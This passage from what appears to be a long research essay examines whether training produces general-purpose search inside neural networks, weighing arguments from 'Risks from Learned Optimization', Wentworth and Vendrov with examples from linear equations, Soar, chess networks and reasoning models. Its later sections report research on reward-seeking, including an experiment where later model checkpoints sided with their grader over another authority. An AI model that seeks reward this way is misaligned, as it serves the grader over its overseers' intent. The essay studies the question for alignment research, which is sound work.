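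The theorem doesn't apply directly to everything Wentworth had in mind. Wolpert and Macready exclude *branch and bound*, a family of methods that discard partial solutions based on their costs, and A* uses partial costs in much the same way. Elimination doesn't query a black box. A general-purpose search process in Wentworth's sense receives a description of its problem, which may contain far more information than a few queried values would. Wentworth's essay notes a different limit for solvers of this kind. Solving every problem that has a compact description would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method does that efficiently. Under either limit, "general" has to mean general over some limited class of problems.

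### Who decides what is broad enough

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against taking the theorems to mean that all problems are equally likely. Averaging over all problems is a mathematical tool. The positive result behind it is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" (in a sense unrelated to AI alignment) with the distribution of problems it faces. Research on the traveling salesman problem has presumably produced algorithms that suit the instances researchers care about, even though nobody has written that distribution down.

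This fits Wentworth's account of heuristics rather well. A planner gains by exploiting constraints that stay the same across the problems in its environment. Without such constraints, "find a free time first" would help no more than any other rule. It also gives a reason for Wentworth's proviso that the broad range of problems should ideally come from "some realistic environment".

McDermott (2019) argues in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that this range could be very broad. McDermott points out that the theorem is about sets of functions, not fields such as vehicle routing or engineering design, so it doesn't imply that an algorithm needs tailoring to each field, as people often assume. One algorithm could beat random search in every field people care about and do worse only on functions nobody wants to optimize. McDermott writes that generic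 algorithms are already specialized in this sense, because researchers kept the ones that worked on "problems of interest" and abandoned the rest.

McDermott deliberately leaves "problems of interest" undefined, which is reasonable for choosing an algorithm but less satisfactory in a definition that has to classify cases. Elimination is general relative to the problems of an engineer who has already written down the equations, but narrow relative to those of an office manager. Neither class of problems is the correct one, so the person applying the definition picks one, often without saying so.

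*Searching for Search* suggests a more discriminating requirement, that a general-purpose searcher must find exploitable features of a problem *at runtime*, while working on it, and use them to break the problem into manageable pieces. Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on Wentworth's essay, proposed a similar test of whether a system can generate new heuristics for new tasks or only reuses a few it already has. Elimination fails both, because mathematicians found the useful feature of linear systems long ago and built it into the procedure. A* with a fixed table of estimates fails too. A* does better when combined with a program that relaxes each new problem to produce its estimates, and a person planning an unfamiliar errand does better still.

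With this addition, the definition would much more closely match the examples Wentworth cares about. But it would also restrict how a system works internally, which the definition did not do before. Someone applying it would have to find out whether the system works out its shortcuts when given a problem or had them from the start, and it isn't always possible to tell that from a list of the problems it can solve.

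## Lookup tables and stored answers

A lookup table that lists the right plan for every problem in a broad class would fit Wentworth's definition, which depends only on a solver's inputs and outputs. Wentworth replies that search excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This rules out small tables, but a large enough table covers as many problems as any other solver. It is even retargetable, since the goal can be part of what the user looks up.

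Hardly anyone would say that reading an entry from a list is searching for a plan, so the definition seems to need another condition. Requiring a solver to evaluate something when it is used would exclude the table, but it would also exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination, and Wentworth's definition deliberately leaves evaluation out. Another possible condition is a limit on size.

### How big the table would be

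Two linear equations in two unknowns have six coefficients, counting the right-hand sides. If each coefficient is an 8-bit number, there are 2^48 possible systems, or about 280 trillion, and a lookup table needs an entry for each. At 8 bytes per entry, the table would take up about 2.25 petabytes, which would fit in a data center. For three equations in three unknowns, it would need far more storage than exists in the world.

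| Unknowns | Coefficients | Entries in the table | Row operations in elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2^48, about 2.8 × 10^14 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 2^96, about 8 × 10^28 | 9 |
| 10 | 110 | 2^880, about 8 × 10^264 | 100 |

The last column gives the maximum number of operations elimination would need, ignoring row swaps. The same short program handles all three cases, so a size limit excludes the table but not elimination. Wentworth could answer the lookup-table objection by adding a size limit, but that would not answer Vendrov's counterexample.

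The limit has to apply to the space the solver takes up, not to its description length (the length of the shortest program that specifies it). The table for two equations has a very short description, because a few lines of code could run elimination on every possible system and record the results.

The table also doesn't avoid the work of solving equations, since some other solver has to fill it beforehand. At a billion systems per second, this would take a little over three days for systems of two equations and about 2.5 trillion years for systems of three.

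Another possible condition is that a solver must handle problems nobody listed in advance. Elimination can handle a coefficient of 300 without any change, while the 8-bit table has no entry for it. No finite table can cover an unlimited class of problems, such as those for maps of any size. But a complete table for a finite class lists every problem in that class, so this condition doesn't exclude such a table.

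Some programs fall between the table and elimination. Swapping two equations doesn't change their solution, so a program could put them in a standard order before looking them up, which would cut the number of entries almost in half. It could remove more entries by rescaling each equation to a standard form. Each rule replaces some storage with some computation. Elimination replaces the whole table, because its row operations turn every system with a unique solution into a form from which the program can read off the answer.

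### Retrieval and search in Soar

Newell described this kind of trade-off as one between *preparation* and *deliberation*. A system can store in advance what it will need, or work out an answer when a problem arrives. Soar, a program Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, does both.

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, explain that Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, but that its long-term memory works differently. The memory consists of rules, each with conditions and some stored content. When the conditions match the current situation, the rule adds its content to a temporary working memory. This is retrieval, and it fits into Soar's problem solving as follows:

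1. Soar retrieves the content of every matching rule, including preferences about what to do next.
2. If the preferences settle the choice, Soar acts on it.
3. If they are incomplete or inconsistent, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches a problem space to resolve the difficulty.
4. When the search produces a result, Soar stores it as a new rule, called a *chunk*.

The next time a relevant situation comes up, the chunk supplies the result immediately, "producing in one step what took many steps originally".

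A chunk covers more situations than a single entry in a lookup table would. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, describe how Soar traces a result back to the facts it depended on and makes only those facts the conditions of the chunk. Soar also replaces some specific objects with variables. The chunk can then apply in new situations that differ from the original in irrelevant ways.

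Retrieval can involve a search of its own. Suppose a rule matches two-step paths. Its conditions are that the current position is x, x connects to z, and z connects to y. If the current position is B, which connects to C, D and E, and both C and D connect to A, then matching produces one match for the first condition, three for the first two, and two for all three. Tambe and colleagues call this *k-search*, for search of the knowledge base, to distinguish it from problem-space search.

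They distinguish k-search from problem-space search by whether the rest of the system can guide it. Matching in k-search is a fixed process that runs to completion without redirection, whereas Soar can use further knowledge to guide a problem-space search. Both involve alternatives, since k-search also generates partial matches and abandons some, such as the one that leads to E. On this view, someone can compare candidates while merely remembering something.

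Stored results can make a system slower. Tambe and colleagues measured Soar on eight tasks before and after it learned chunks. The number of actions fell by a factor of between 5 and 14 on every task, but the total time spent matching rules rose on four of them. On a magic-square puzzle, where Soar added only five chunks, it took about 6.6 times fewer actions, but each one took about 25 times as long, so the task took four times as long. On a set of syllogisms, Soar became ten times faster. Chunks that were slow to match turned up in only four of several dozen tasks, but they show that a system using stored answers must spend time finding the right one as well as storing it.

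Preparation also has a more basic limit. Newell and colleagues argue that we generally can't know in advance all the knowledge a computation will use, because "that would imply that the computation had already been carried out". Someone has already carried it out for the table of linear systems, but nobody had done so for Benito's one-off office jobs.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Machine learning has a similar distinction. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes systems that optimize when given a problem from systems that learned in advance what good answers look like.

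*Direct optimization* computes a good response to a new situation on the spot. The standard example is a game program that builds a tree of possible moves each time it chooses one. The name is unfortunate because numerical analysts use "direct method" for procedures like elimination, which don't try out answers.

*Amortized optimization* uses a set of problems and good solutions to fit a function that maps problems to solutions. Collecting the solutions and fitting the function may take a lot of work, but the function can then answer each new problem with little work. The method is called "amortized" because the initial work is spread over many uses.

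Suppose the problem is to find the side y of a square with area c. A direct optimizer looks for

y that minimizes (y² − c)²

each time someone gives it a value of c. An amortized optimizer instead starts with solved examples (cᵢ, yᵢ) and looks for

θ that minimizes Σ (f_θ(cᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where f_θ is a function with adjustable parameters θ. After that it answers every question with f_θ(c), without calculating y² − c.

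If the examples are squares of area 1 and 4, with sides 1 and 2, and f_θ is a straight line, the fit is f(c) = (c + 2)/3. For an area of 2.25, this gives 1.42, close to the correct side length of 1.5. For an area of 100, it gives 34 instead of 10. The error is large there because the function extends a pattern from its examples. A lookup table with the same two examples would give no answer for either area.

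Millidge expects that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, while an amortized one would only get better at modeling the solutions in its data. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, but an amortized program would have to be trained on millions of games. Many systems combine the two, for example by using a learned function to choose which branches a tree search explores first.

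Most of today's neural networks are amortized optimizers in this sense, including those that learn from rewards without planning. Millidge writes that in such a system "all the optimization occurred during training". But Millidge allows that training might produce a direct optimizer inside the fitted function, because the best way to predict the solution to some problems could be to solve them. That would be very close to the learned optimizer of the 2019 paper. Millidge thought direct optimization would be hard to implement in a network with a fixed number of layers and no way to loop or branch, though passing information from one run to the next could help.

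### Chess without look-ahead code

Chess is a good test case because programmers can run a network with or without a tree search. DeepMind trained AlphaZero's policy network, the part that suggests moves, on the results of such searches. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A tree search then explores where those moves lead and devotes 25%, 70% and 5% of its effort to them, because the second move looks most promising. Training adjusts the network toward the new percentages. The next search starts from the improved network, and the cycle repeats over a huge number of games the program plays against itself.

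Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network without look-ahead code could approximate Stockfish 16, a very strong search-based chess engine, by learning from its evaluations. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network had 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. But Ruoss and colleagues note that it reached this level only against human opponents. The network didn't fully match Stockfish, and they didn't know whether a larger one would.

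A network of this size can't be a literal table of positions, since chess has more than 10^40 of them. Chess programmers use lookup tables, but only for known openings and endgames with a few pieces left. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later network, trained with Stockfish 17 as its teacher, that can produce a move for any position.

People often call these systems "searchless", which is slightly misleading for the one that reached 2895. It learned to estimate the value of moves, so it chooses by scoring the legal moves and taking the best. With 30 legal moves, it compares 30 candidates, although no code simulates what might happen afterward. A policy network is a clearer example of a searchless system because it gives probabilities for all the moves at once.

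The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, is probably the best example to consider. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a version called BT4, which chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Five games against someone well below grandmaster strength are weak evidence for the "grandmaster-level" in the title. Ruoss and colleagues provide better evidence, since they credit Leela's networks with higher ratings than their own when neither uses explicit search.

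Search still helps a lot at the highest level of chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings, because the opponents and time limits differ.

In some chess positions, stored knowledge also seems to replace a very long search. In a *fortress*, the weaker side has a defense that the stronger side can never break through. An engine that looks many moves ahead may miss this and still count the stronger side's extra pieces as an advantage. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network with no look-ahead code finding the only move that reaches a draw in such a position, and correctly evaluating the position as drawn. The example is hand-picked, but it fits Newell and Simon's idea of substituting recognition for search.

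### The dispute over AlphaZero's policy network

A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputed Vendrov's guess that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search when it runs alone. The commenter thought the network was probably the current system that "most clearly performs search".

The commenter argued that search is central to human abilities. People can build steam engines without generations of breeding better engineers, and the commenter doubted that a bundle of heuristics could do this without a long period of trial and error first. This is a good argument that people don't rely only on amortized answers, since nobody had a set of solved steam engines to learn from. It is much weaker for the policy network, which did go through a long period of trial and error in self-play. That training could have given the network either a way of searching or a very large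 bundle of heuristics.

Neither definition of search clearly supports the commenter. The network scores many candidate moves, but an image classifier also scores many categories, so scoring options isn't enough to count as search in the narrow sense. The network would also have to work out where the moves lead, and researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

The policy network is hard to count as search in the wide sense because it has only one goal. Suppose a player wants to get a knight to a particular corner as soon as possible and doesn't care who wins. A plain tree search could do this with a new rule for scoring positions. The policy network would recommend the same moves as before, because it has no input for a different goal. Even the full AlphaZero would have trouble, since its search relies on learned estimates of who will win. The policy network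 handles an enormous number of positions, but on Wentworth's own account it lacks the most important property of general-purpose search, the ability to take on different goals.

Vendrov was less sure how the network would behave in unfamiliar situations. He thought it might go wrong in ways similar to the search, because it had learned to imitate the search's outcome. Another commenter suggested that the kind of search used in training could affect a network's behavior far from its training data, even if it made no visible difference on inputs close to that data.

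Neither of them offered a test, and the example of the squares gives some reason for doubt. The straight line matched the correct answers on its two examples, then failed at an area of 100 in a way that a search for the side would not have. A chess network has learned far more than a straight line, so it may imitate the search over a much wider range.

### Where the optimization happened

The systems differ in how much of the work they do before anyone gives them a problem.

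| System | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Table of linear systems | A solver works out every entry | Retrieves one entry |
| Elimination | Mathematicians design the procedure | Computes the answer without comparing possible answers |
| Soar with a suitable chunk | Soar searches a problem space | Matches rules and retrieves the result |
| AlphaZero's or Leela's policy network alone | Tree search finds better moves, and training fits the network to them | Runs the network once |
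| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish evaluates moves, and training fits the network to the results | Scores the legal moves and picks the best |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Same as for its policy network | Examines tens of thousands of positions per move |

Someone would have to redo the work in the middle column to give the table of linear systems or the policy network a different goal. Timing is relevant to the risk argument because a system that optimizes only before use can't apply the same skill to a new objective during use.

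But timing can't replace either definition of search. Elimination computes its answer during use, yet it compares no candidates. The policy network's entry, "runs the network once", also leaves out what the network computes. A network trained by amortized optimization may or may not also optimize when it runs.

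## The argument that training produces internal search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main theoretical arguments for expecting training to produce networks that optimize when they run. One is based on the variety of situations a network has to handle, and the other on a preference for short descriptions. In 2019 they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a learned optimizer.

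"Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't predict that training will produce an internal optimizer for every task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game doesn't need an internal optimizer.

### Varied situations

The first argument measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them by working out what to do in each situation as it comes up.

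Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so in many cases Hubinger and colleagues expected training to do most of the work. But training has to prepare for every situation, while the network only has to deal with the one it is in. Their toy model of this assumes that training settles on the value of x that maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x.

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
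- P is the base optimizer's total optimization power in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the network itself contributes in each situation.
- f(x) is the number of bits the base optimizer must spend to get a network that can contribute x.

After using f(x) bits, the base optimizer has P − f(x) bits left for tuning, which it must spread over N situations. The network applies all x of its own bits to the current situation.

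Suppose P = 1000 and f(x) = x². The slope of the total with respect to x is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. The base optimizer can't use more than P, so x² is at most 1000 and x is at most about 31.6.

| N | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total bits | Total with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1000.25 | 1000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

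With 10 situations, the network's own optimizing contributes about 5% of the bits, and the network could do almost as well without it. With 50 situations, it contributes about 77%. Training therefore gains more from a network that does its own optimizing when the environment is more varied. Nobody has measured f, so the particular numbers mean little, but this trend doesn't depend on them much.

The choice of f(x) = x² favors internal optimizers in one respect, because it lets training add a little optimization using very few bits. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Suppose, then, that any internal optimizer requires 200 bits in addition to x². With 10 situations, the network with x = 5 now has a total of only 82.5, and training does better with no optimizer. Above about 28 situations, an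 optimizer can raise the total. But even with 50, an optimizer that contributes less than about 4.4 bits lowers it. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the loss, so it might never get past these weak optimizers to one that helps. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of *reachability*.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Fifty mazes count as fifty situations if each needs a separate list of turns, but as only one if a single rule solves them all. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is somewhat vague for this reason. Variety also doesn't always push a network toward one general method. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three results of training on a changing mixture of objectives, which it calls ecological generalists, conditional policies and strategy churn.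 Which one appears depends on how easily the network can tell its training environments apart and how much pressure it is under to share circuitry between them. A network with ample capacity and clearly labeled environments could presumably learn a separate policy for each.

None of this requires the network to compare candidates. At this point in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues use "search" and "optimization" interchangeably, and x only measures how far the network narrows down its options. Finding the lowest of the 121 grid points on the earlier quadratic took about 6.9 bits. Elimination finds the same point without evaluating the others, and would also count as about 6.9 bits.

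This argument is about general-purpose search, because its model assumes that f(x) is the same however many situations there are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this assumption by calling optimization "a general algorithm that looks the same" in every environment. If the base optimizer had to build a new solver for each situation, the work required would rise with N and the advantage of internal search would disappear.

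The paper's main practical example was board games. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 used a hand-coded tree search, and the paper suggested that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well. Networks without look-ahead code have since reached grandmaster level. Researchers can look for a learned tree search in these networks, but their playing strength doesn't establish that they contain one.

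The paper also mentions that people often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts their behavior may need to represent optimization, and could then reuse that machinery for its own decisions. This seems quite relevant to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. But Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about whether human reasoning is search, and the same question would apply to a network that copied it.

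### Short descriptions

The second argument has three premises:

1. Some tasks need a very complex policy.
2. Other things being equal, training favors less complex networks.
3. A search procedure is a compressed version of the complex policy it produces.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this argument with a network trained on a single long, complicated maze. The network could store every turn. If the route has 10,000 junctions with two choices at each, the list takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A program that finds a path through any maze might take a few hundred bytes, and it stays the same length for a maze ten times as large. A base optimizer that favored short programs could therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on one.

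Wentworth had made the point more strongly in a passage that Vendrov quotes. Wentworth thought one could probably rule out "a spread of situationally-activated computations", because such a spread is much less compact than a search process with a simple objective.

But a program can also solve mazes without storing a list of turns or searching. For example, *dead-end filling* solves mazes without loops drawn on squared paper. It fills in any open square that has only one open neighbor, unless that square is the start or the finish, and repeats this until no such squares are left. The remaining open squares are the route. The procedure never builds a route and rejects it, and it scores nothing. Yet the program is short and works on every maze of this kind, with any start and finish. A base optimizer that selected only for short programs would therefore not favor A* over dead-end filling.

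Hubinger and colleagues write that a compressed policy could use general features of the task's structure, and give a learned optimizer as an example. Dead-end filling is another example, and so is elimination, which compresses the huge table of linear systems into a few lines. As it stands, the compression argument supports compact general solvers of any kind, whether or not they search.

To conclude from this that training produces candidate comparison, one would have to show that comparing candidates is usually the most compact way to solve a problem. That claim has some support. Dead-end filling doesn't work in a maze with loops, because it leaves every loop open and the solver still has to choose a way around. A procedure that generates possible answers and checks them needs only a test for what counts as a solution. According to Vendrov, if computation were unlimited, the shortest program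 for a problem would usually be an explicit search with a simple objective.

Vendrov's extreme example is *bogosort*, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest possible sorting program, but this most compact form of candidate comparison is also the slowest. For 20 different items, bogosort needs about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average, while merge sort, a slightly longer program, needs at most 69 comparisons.

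### The cost of running a search

Vendrov objected that description length doesn't account for running time, so a program that runs until the end of the universe can be as simple as one that finishes in a millisecond. Human programmers care about length because they have to write and read the code, and their time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspected that people who expect training to find compact searches are projecting this preference onto gradient descent.

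A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass. Vendrov imagined one that runs no more than 50 steps in sequence, does up to 100 million multiply-adds in each, and has 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters toward the best approximate answers possible within those limits. A search inside the network would use computation and memory that could have run a better policy, so Vendrov thought training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead.

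This constraint is severe for crude candidate comparison. The imagined network performs 5 billion multiply-adds in total. If evaluating one candidate takes 50 million, the network can evaluate 100 candidates, and picking the best contributes 6.6 bits. Doubling the compute budget adds one bit. To contribute the 25 bits in the table's row for 50 situations, the network would have to evaluate about 34 million candidates per answer, with about 150 multiply-adds for each.

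The toy model accounts for the difficulty of building an optimizer but mostly leaves out the computation needed to run it. According to a footnote, limited computation does put some maximum on x. If that maximum were 6.6 bits, then in the environment with 50 situations the network would contribute 6.6 bits and tuning about 19.1, so most of the optimization would still come from training.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected a penalty on description length to favor learned optimizers, but a penalty on running time to disfavor them. With a running-time penalty, training would work out useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the model to optimize when it runs. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer.

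However, ordinary training fixes a network's computation budget without penalizing the network for using it, so a network with spare capacity can search without being penalized. The objection applies when capacity is scarce and good heuristics are available to fill it. Vendrov accordingly made an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where search may be the best use of a network's computation.

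Vendrov also used the objection to weaken the comparison with human evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly and may have too little room for many heuristics, so it may have favored compact procedures, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. The 2019 paper makes the same observation under the name "information funnel". A commenter on Vendrov's post thought Vendrov had overestimated the DNA bottleneck, and doubted that humans would have been so successful using anything other than search.

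### Small weights and short programs

If training strongly favored short programs, that preference might outweigh the disadvantage of needing more computation. Vendrov granted that training favors simpler networks in some sense, but thought the relevant kind of simplicity was a small *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Developers often encourage a small norm directly through *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step.

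Small weights and short programs can pull in opposite directions. Suppose 100 different heuristics agree on every training example. A network could rely on one of them with a weight of 1, or average them all with a weight of 0.01 each. The program that uses one heuristic is shorter. But the squared weights sum to 1 in that case and to only 0.01 for the average, so weight decay favors the bundle. (This ignores the parameters that compute the heuristics, which would count against having so many.)

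Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that compact policies are easier for training to find because they need fewer parameters. The more parameters a policy leaves free to vary, the more of the space of possible networks it takes up. For example, if a network has ten parameters that can each take ten values, there are 10 billion possible networks. A policy that fixes three of the parameters corresponds to 10 million networks, and one that fixes six corresponds to 10,000, so a random choice is 1,000 times as likely to hit the first.

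Vladimir Nesov defended a version of this argument in the comments on Vendrov's post. Gradient descent starts at a random point in parameter space and selects networks by their behavior, so Nesov expected it to find behaviors that fill a lot of that space, which he thought would be the ones with short descriptions. Vendrov replied that a random matrix almost certainly has a complicated behavior because there are so many more complicated behaviors than simple ones, even though any one simple, information-losing behavior may fill more of the space than any one complicated behavior.

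The ten-parameter network shows how both can be right. If there is one simple policy and 900,000 complicated ones, the simple policy is 1,000 times as likely as any particular complicated policy, but the complicated policies together are 900 times as likely as the simple one. Only policies that perform well in training count, so the answer depends on how many complicated policies do, and neither of them had an estimate of that number.

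Vendrov had another reason for doubt. If GPT-3 had a short description, one might expect it to compress into a network 10 to 100 times smaller, but in 2022 the practical limit seemed to be about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Wentworth's essay, wasn't persuaded, because the directions in which a network can vary freely need not line up with individual parameters that someone could delete. He also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that the two kinds of simplicity are related. Networks with fewer and smaller independent features sit in broader regions of low loss, and a penalty on large weights may push toward such networks. Bushnaq wasn't sure that this amounted to description length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two would definitely be a crux.

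Recent results also concern simplicity in the weights, though they don't measure program length. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models' parameters change during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. They found that a rank-1 part of the change recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update has almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-1 update needs only 8,192.

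A change that simple could hardly create a complicated search procedure from scratch. It seems more likely to strengthen abilities the model already acquired in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also suggests this. It reports that "diverse task experts are dense around pretrained weights", and it describes a training method that tries random changes to those weights, tests the results, and combines the predictions of the best resulting models.

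The volume argument assumes a random starting point, so it doesn't carry over neatly to reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how "rich-get-richer" dynamics can amplify whatever tendencies the starting model has. Even if general-purpose search is compact, a workable set of heuristics has a considerable advantage if the pretrained model already contains it and doesn't contain search.

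### Cheaper search and unfamiliar problems

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that general-purpose search doesn't have to generate whole plans and discard most of them. With the numbers used earlier, the shopper in Wentworth's grocery example chose one of 8,192 trips by making 92 small checks, which is 13 bits of selection. Choosing the best of 100 complete trips gives about half as many bits. Heuristics such as "find a free time first" serve many different goals, so a network would have to learn them only once.

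Wentworth's other argument is that recursive problem solving creates subproblems with their own goals, so a single retargetable solver, which accepts a goal as an input, can replace many solvers with fixed goals. Wentworth concluded that training should favor retargetable search over search with a fixed goal.

Both arguments still depend partly on compactness, but Vendrov accepted the one about heuristics. Vendrov thought general ways of generating heuristics, such as dropping constraints, were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, even with the computational overhead. Recursion seemed relevant only to *recurrent* networks, which can run the same parameters repeatedly. The transformers in common use go through each layer once per pass. To call a procedure a second time within a pass, a transformer would need another copy of it in its later layers, so recursion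 wouldn't make the network more compact.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, proposed a reason that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations unlike any that have happened before, so they couldn't have memorized a correct or even nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to be general. Ruthenis thought developers were already creating a similar pressure by not repeating training examples. Wentworth called the point "very good and important".

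The use of fresh examples in training probably supports the argument more than compactness does. But a new example is not necessarily a new kind of problem. A network trained on the square roots of a million numbers could estimate the root of another by interpolating, without computing it from the definition. Fresh examples penalize memorization, but they penalize stored heuristics only if interpolation doesn't work on them. Even then, training rewards any method that solves unfamiliar problems, and it favors comparing candidates only when the problems can't be solved in a better way.

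### Reasoning in writing

Vendrov's budget of 50 serial steps no longer describes how models answer hard questions. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, writes out long reasoning before it answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as a surprisingly fast replication of o1. A variant, R1-Zero, showed that large-scale reinforcement learning alone could lead a language model to reason this way.

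Such a model still performs a fixed number of steps for each token, a word or piece of a word. But it reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next one, so later steps can build on earlier ones. At 50 steps per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 500,000 serial steps. The model also uses the same parameters for every token, so it can apply one procedure to a problem and then to a subproblem. This largely meets Vendrov's condition for recursion, although the architecture is still a transformer.

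Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated the effect in general terms. They expected the ability to save and recall information to favor learned optimizers, because it gives a network more time to finish its computations. They were thinking of recurrent networks, but a written line of reasoning serves much the same purpose. Each token holds rather little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

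Extra steps also have some drawbacks. Kimi 1.5's developers, who released it in the same month as R1, lengthened its reasoning gradually, partly to reduce "overthinking". Some training also penalizes long reasoning directly. The 2019 paper expected this kind of penalty on running time to discourage learned optimizers.

On balance, the objection that search takes too much computation is much weaker than it was in 2022, for both senses of "search", because models can now reason in writing. A model can use 10,000 tokens to try one approach after another or to carry out a long calculation that never branches, and training rewards whichever gets the right answer.

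### What varied training favors

Researchers have recently returned to the argument from variety, applying it to reinforcement learning and mostly avoiding the word "search". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selecting among patterns of thought according to the behavior they cause, with some patterns more likely than others from the start. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, builds a mathematical toy model of that process to study when training produces a *reward-seeker*, an AI model that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. Training could instead produce a set of local skills, one for each training environment, which in the extreme case is just a lookup table of good actions.

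A simple calculation shows why more varied training should favor a general strategy over local skills. Suppose 1,000 training steps are divided equally among N environments. A local skill improves only in its own environment, while each step of training a general strategy in one environment also counts as a tenth of a step in every other. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 100 steps and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 190, about 2 times as many. With 500 environments, each local skill gets 2 steps and the general strategy gets about 102, or about 51 times as many. This calculation is another form of the 2019 model's division by N.

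In the model in *Physics of RL*, training on more environments makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. Enough extra variety can make it dominant even if it starts out rarer. The model assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker perform the task, which its author considers "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter wanted the model to account for a disadvantage of reward-seeking, which may not be worth learning if it still depends on the local skill in each environment. The commenter noted that arithmetic generalizes well too and has nothing to do with reward.

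Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account. Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against training runs with different pipelines and models, and present such measurements as a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers could test the argument from variety this way.

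The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI published in July 2026, researchers took versions of one model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader and another authority wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the effect didn't replicate. This suggests that the outcome depends on details of the training, though one null result on another model doesn't refute the earlier finding.

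Reward-seeking also differs from search. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a model can plan ahead without treating its reward as something to influence, and can drift into manipulating its reward without planning ahead. But the general mechanism carries over to search. If skill at planning transfers between environments better than local habits do, varied training should favor it for the same reason. People's skill at planning does seem to transfer this way, but that is weak evidence about trained networks.

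### Where the meaning changes

The premises of the 2019 argument don't all need the same sense of "search".

| Premise | Sense it needs |
|---|---|
| The network can do optimization work that training would otherwise do | Either, since a direct solver also narrows down the options |
| Building the optimizer costs the same however varied the environment is | General-purpose search |
| The procedure is shorter than the policy it produces | Either, though crude candidate comparison is often shortest if running time doesn't matter |
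| A network that searches selects its outputs by some criterion, which serves as its objective | Candidate comparison |

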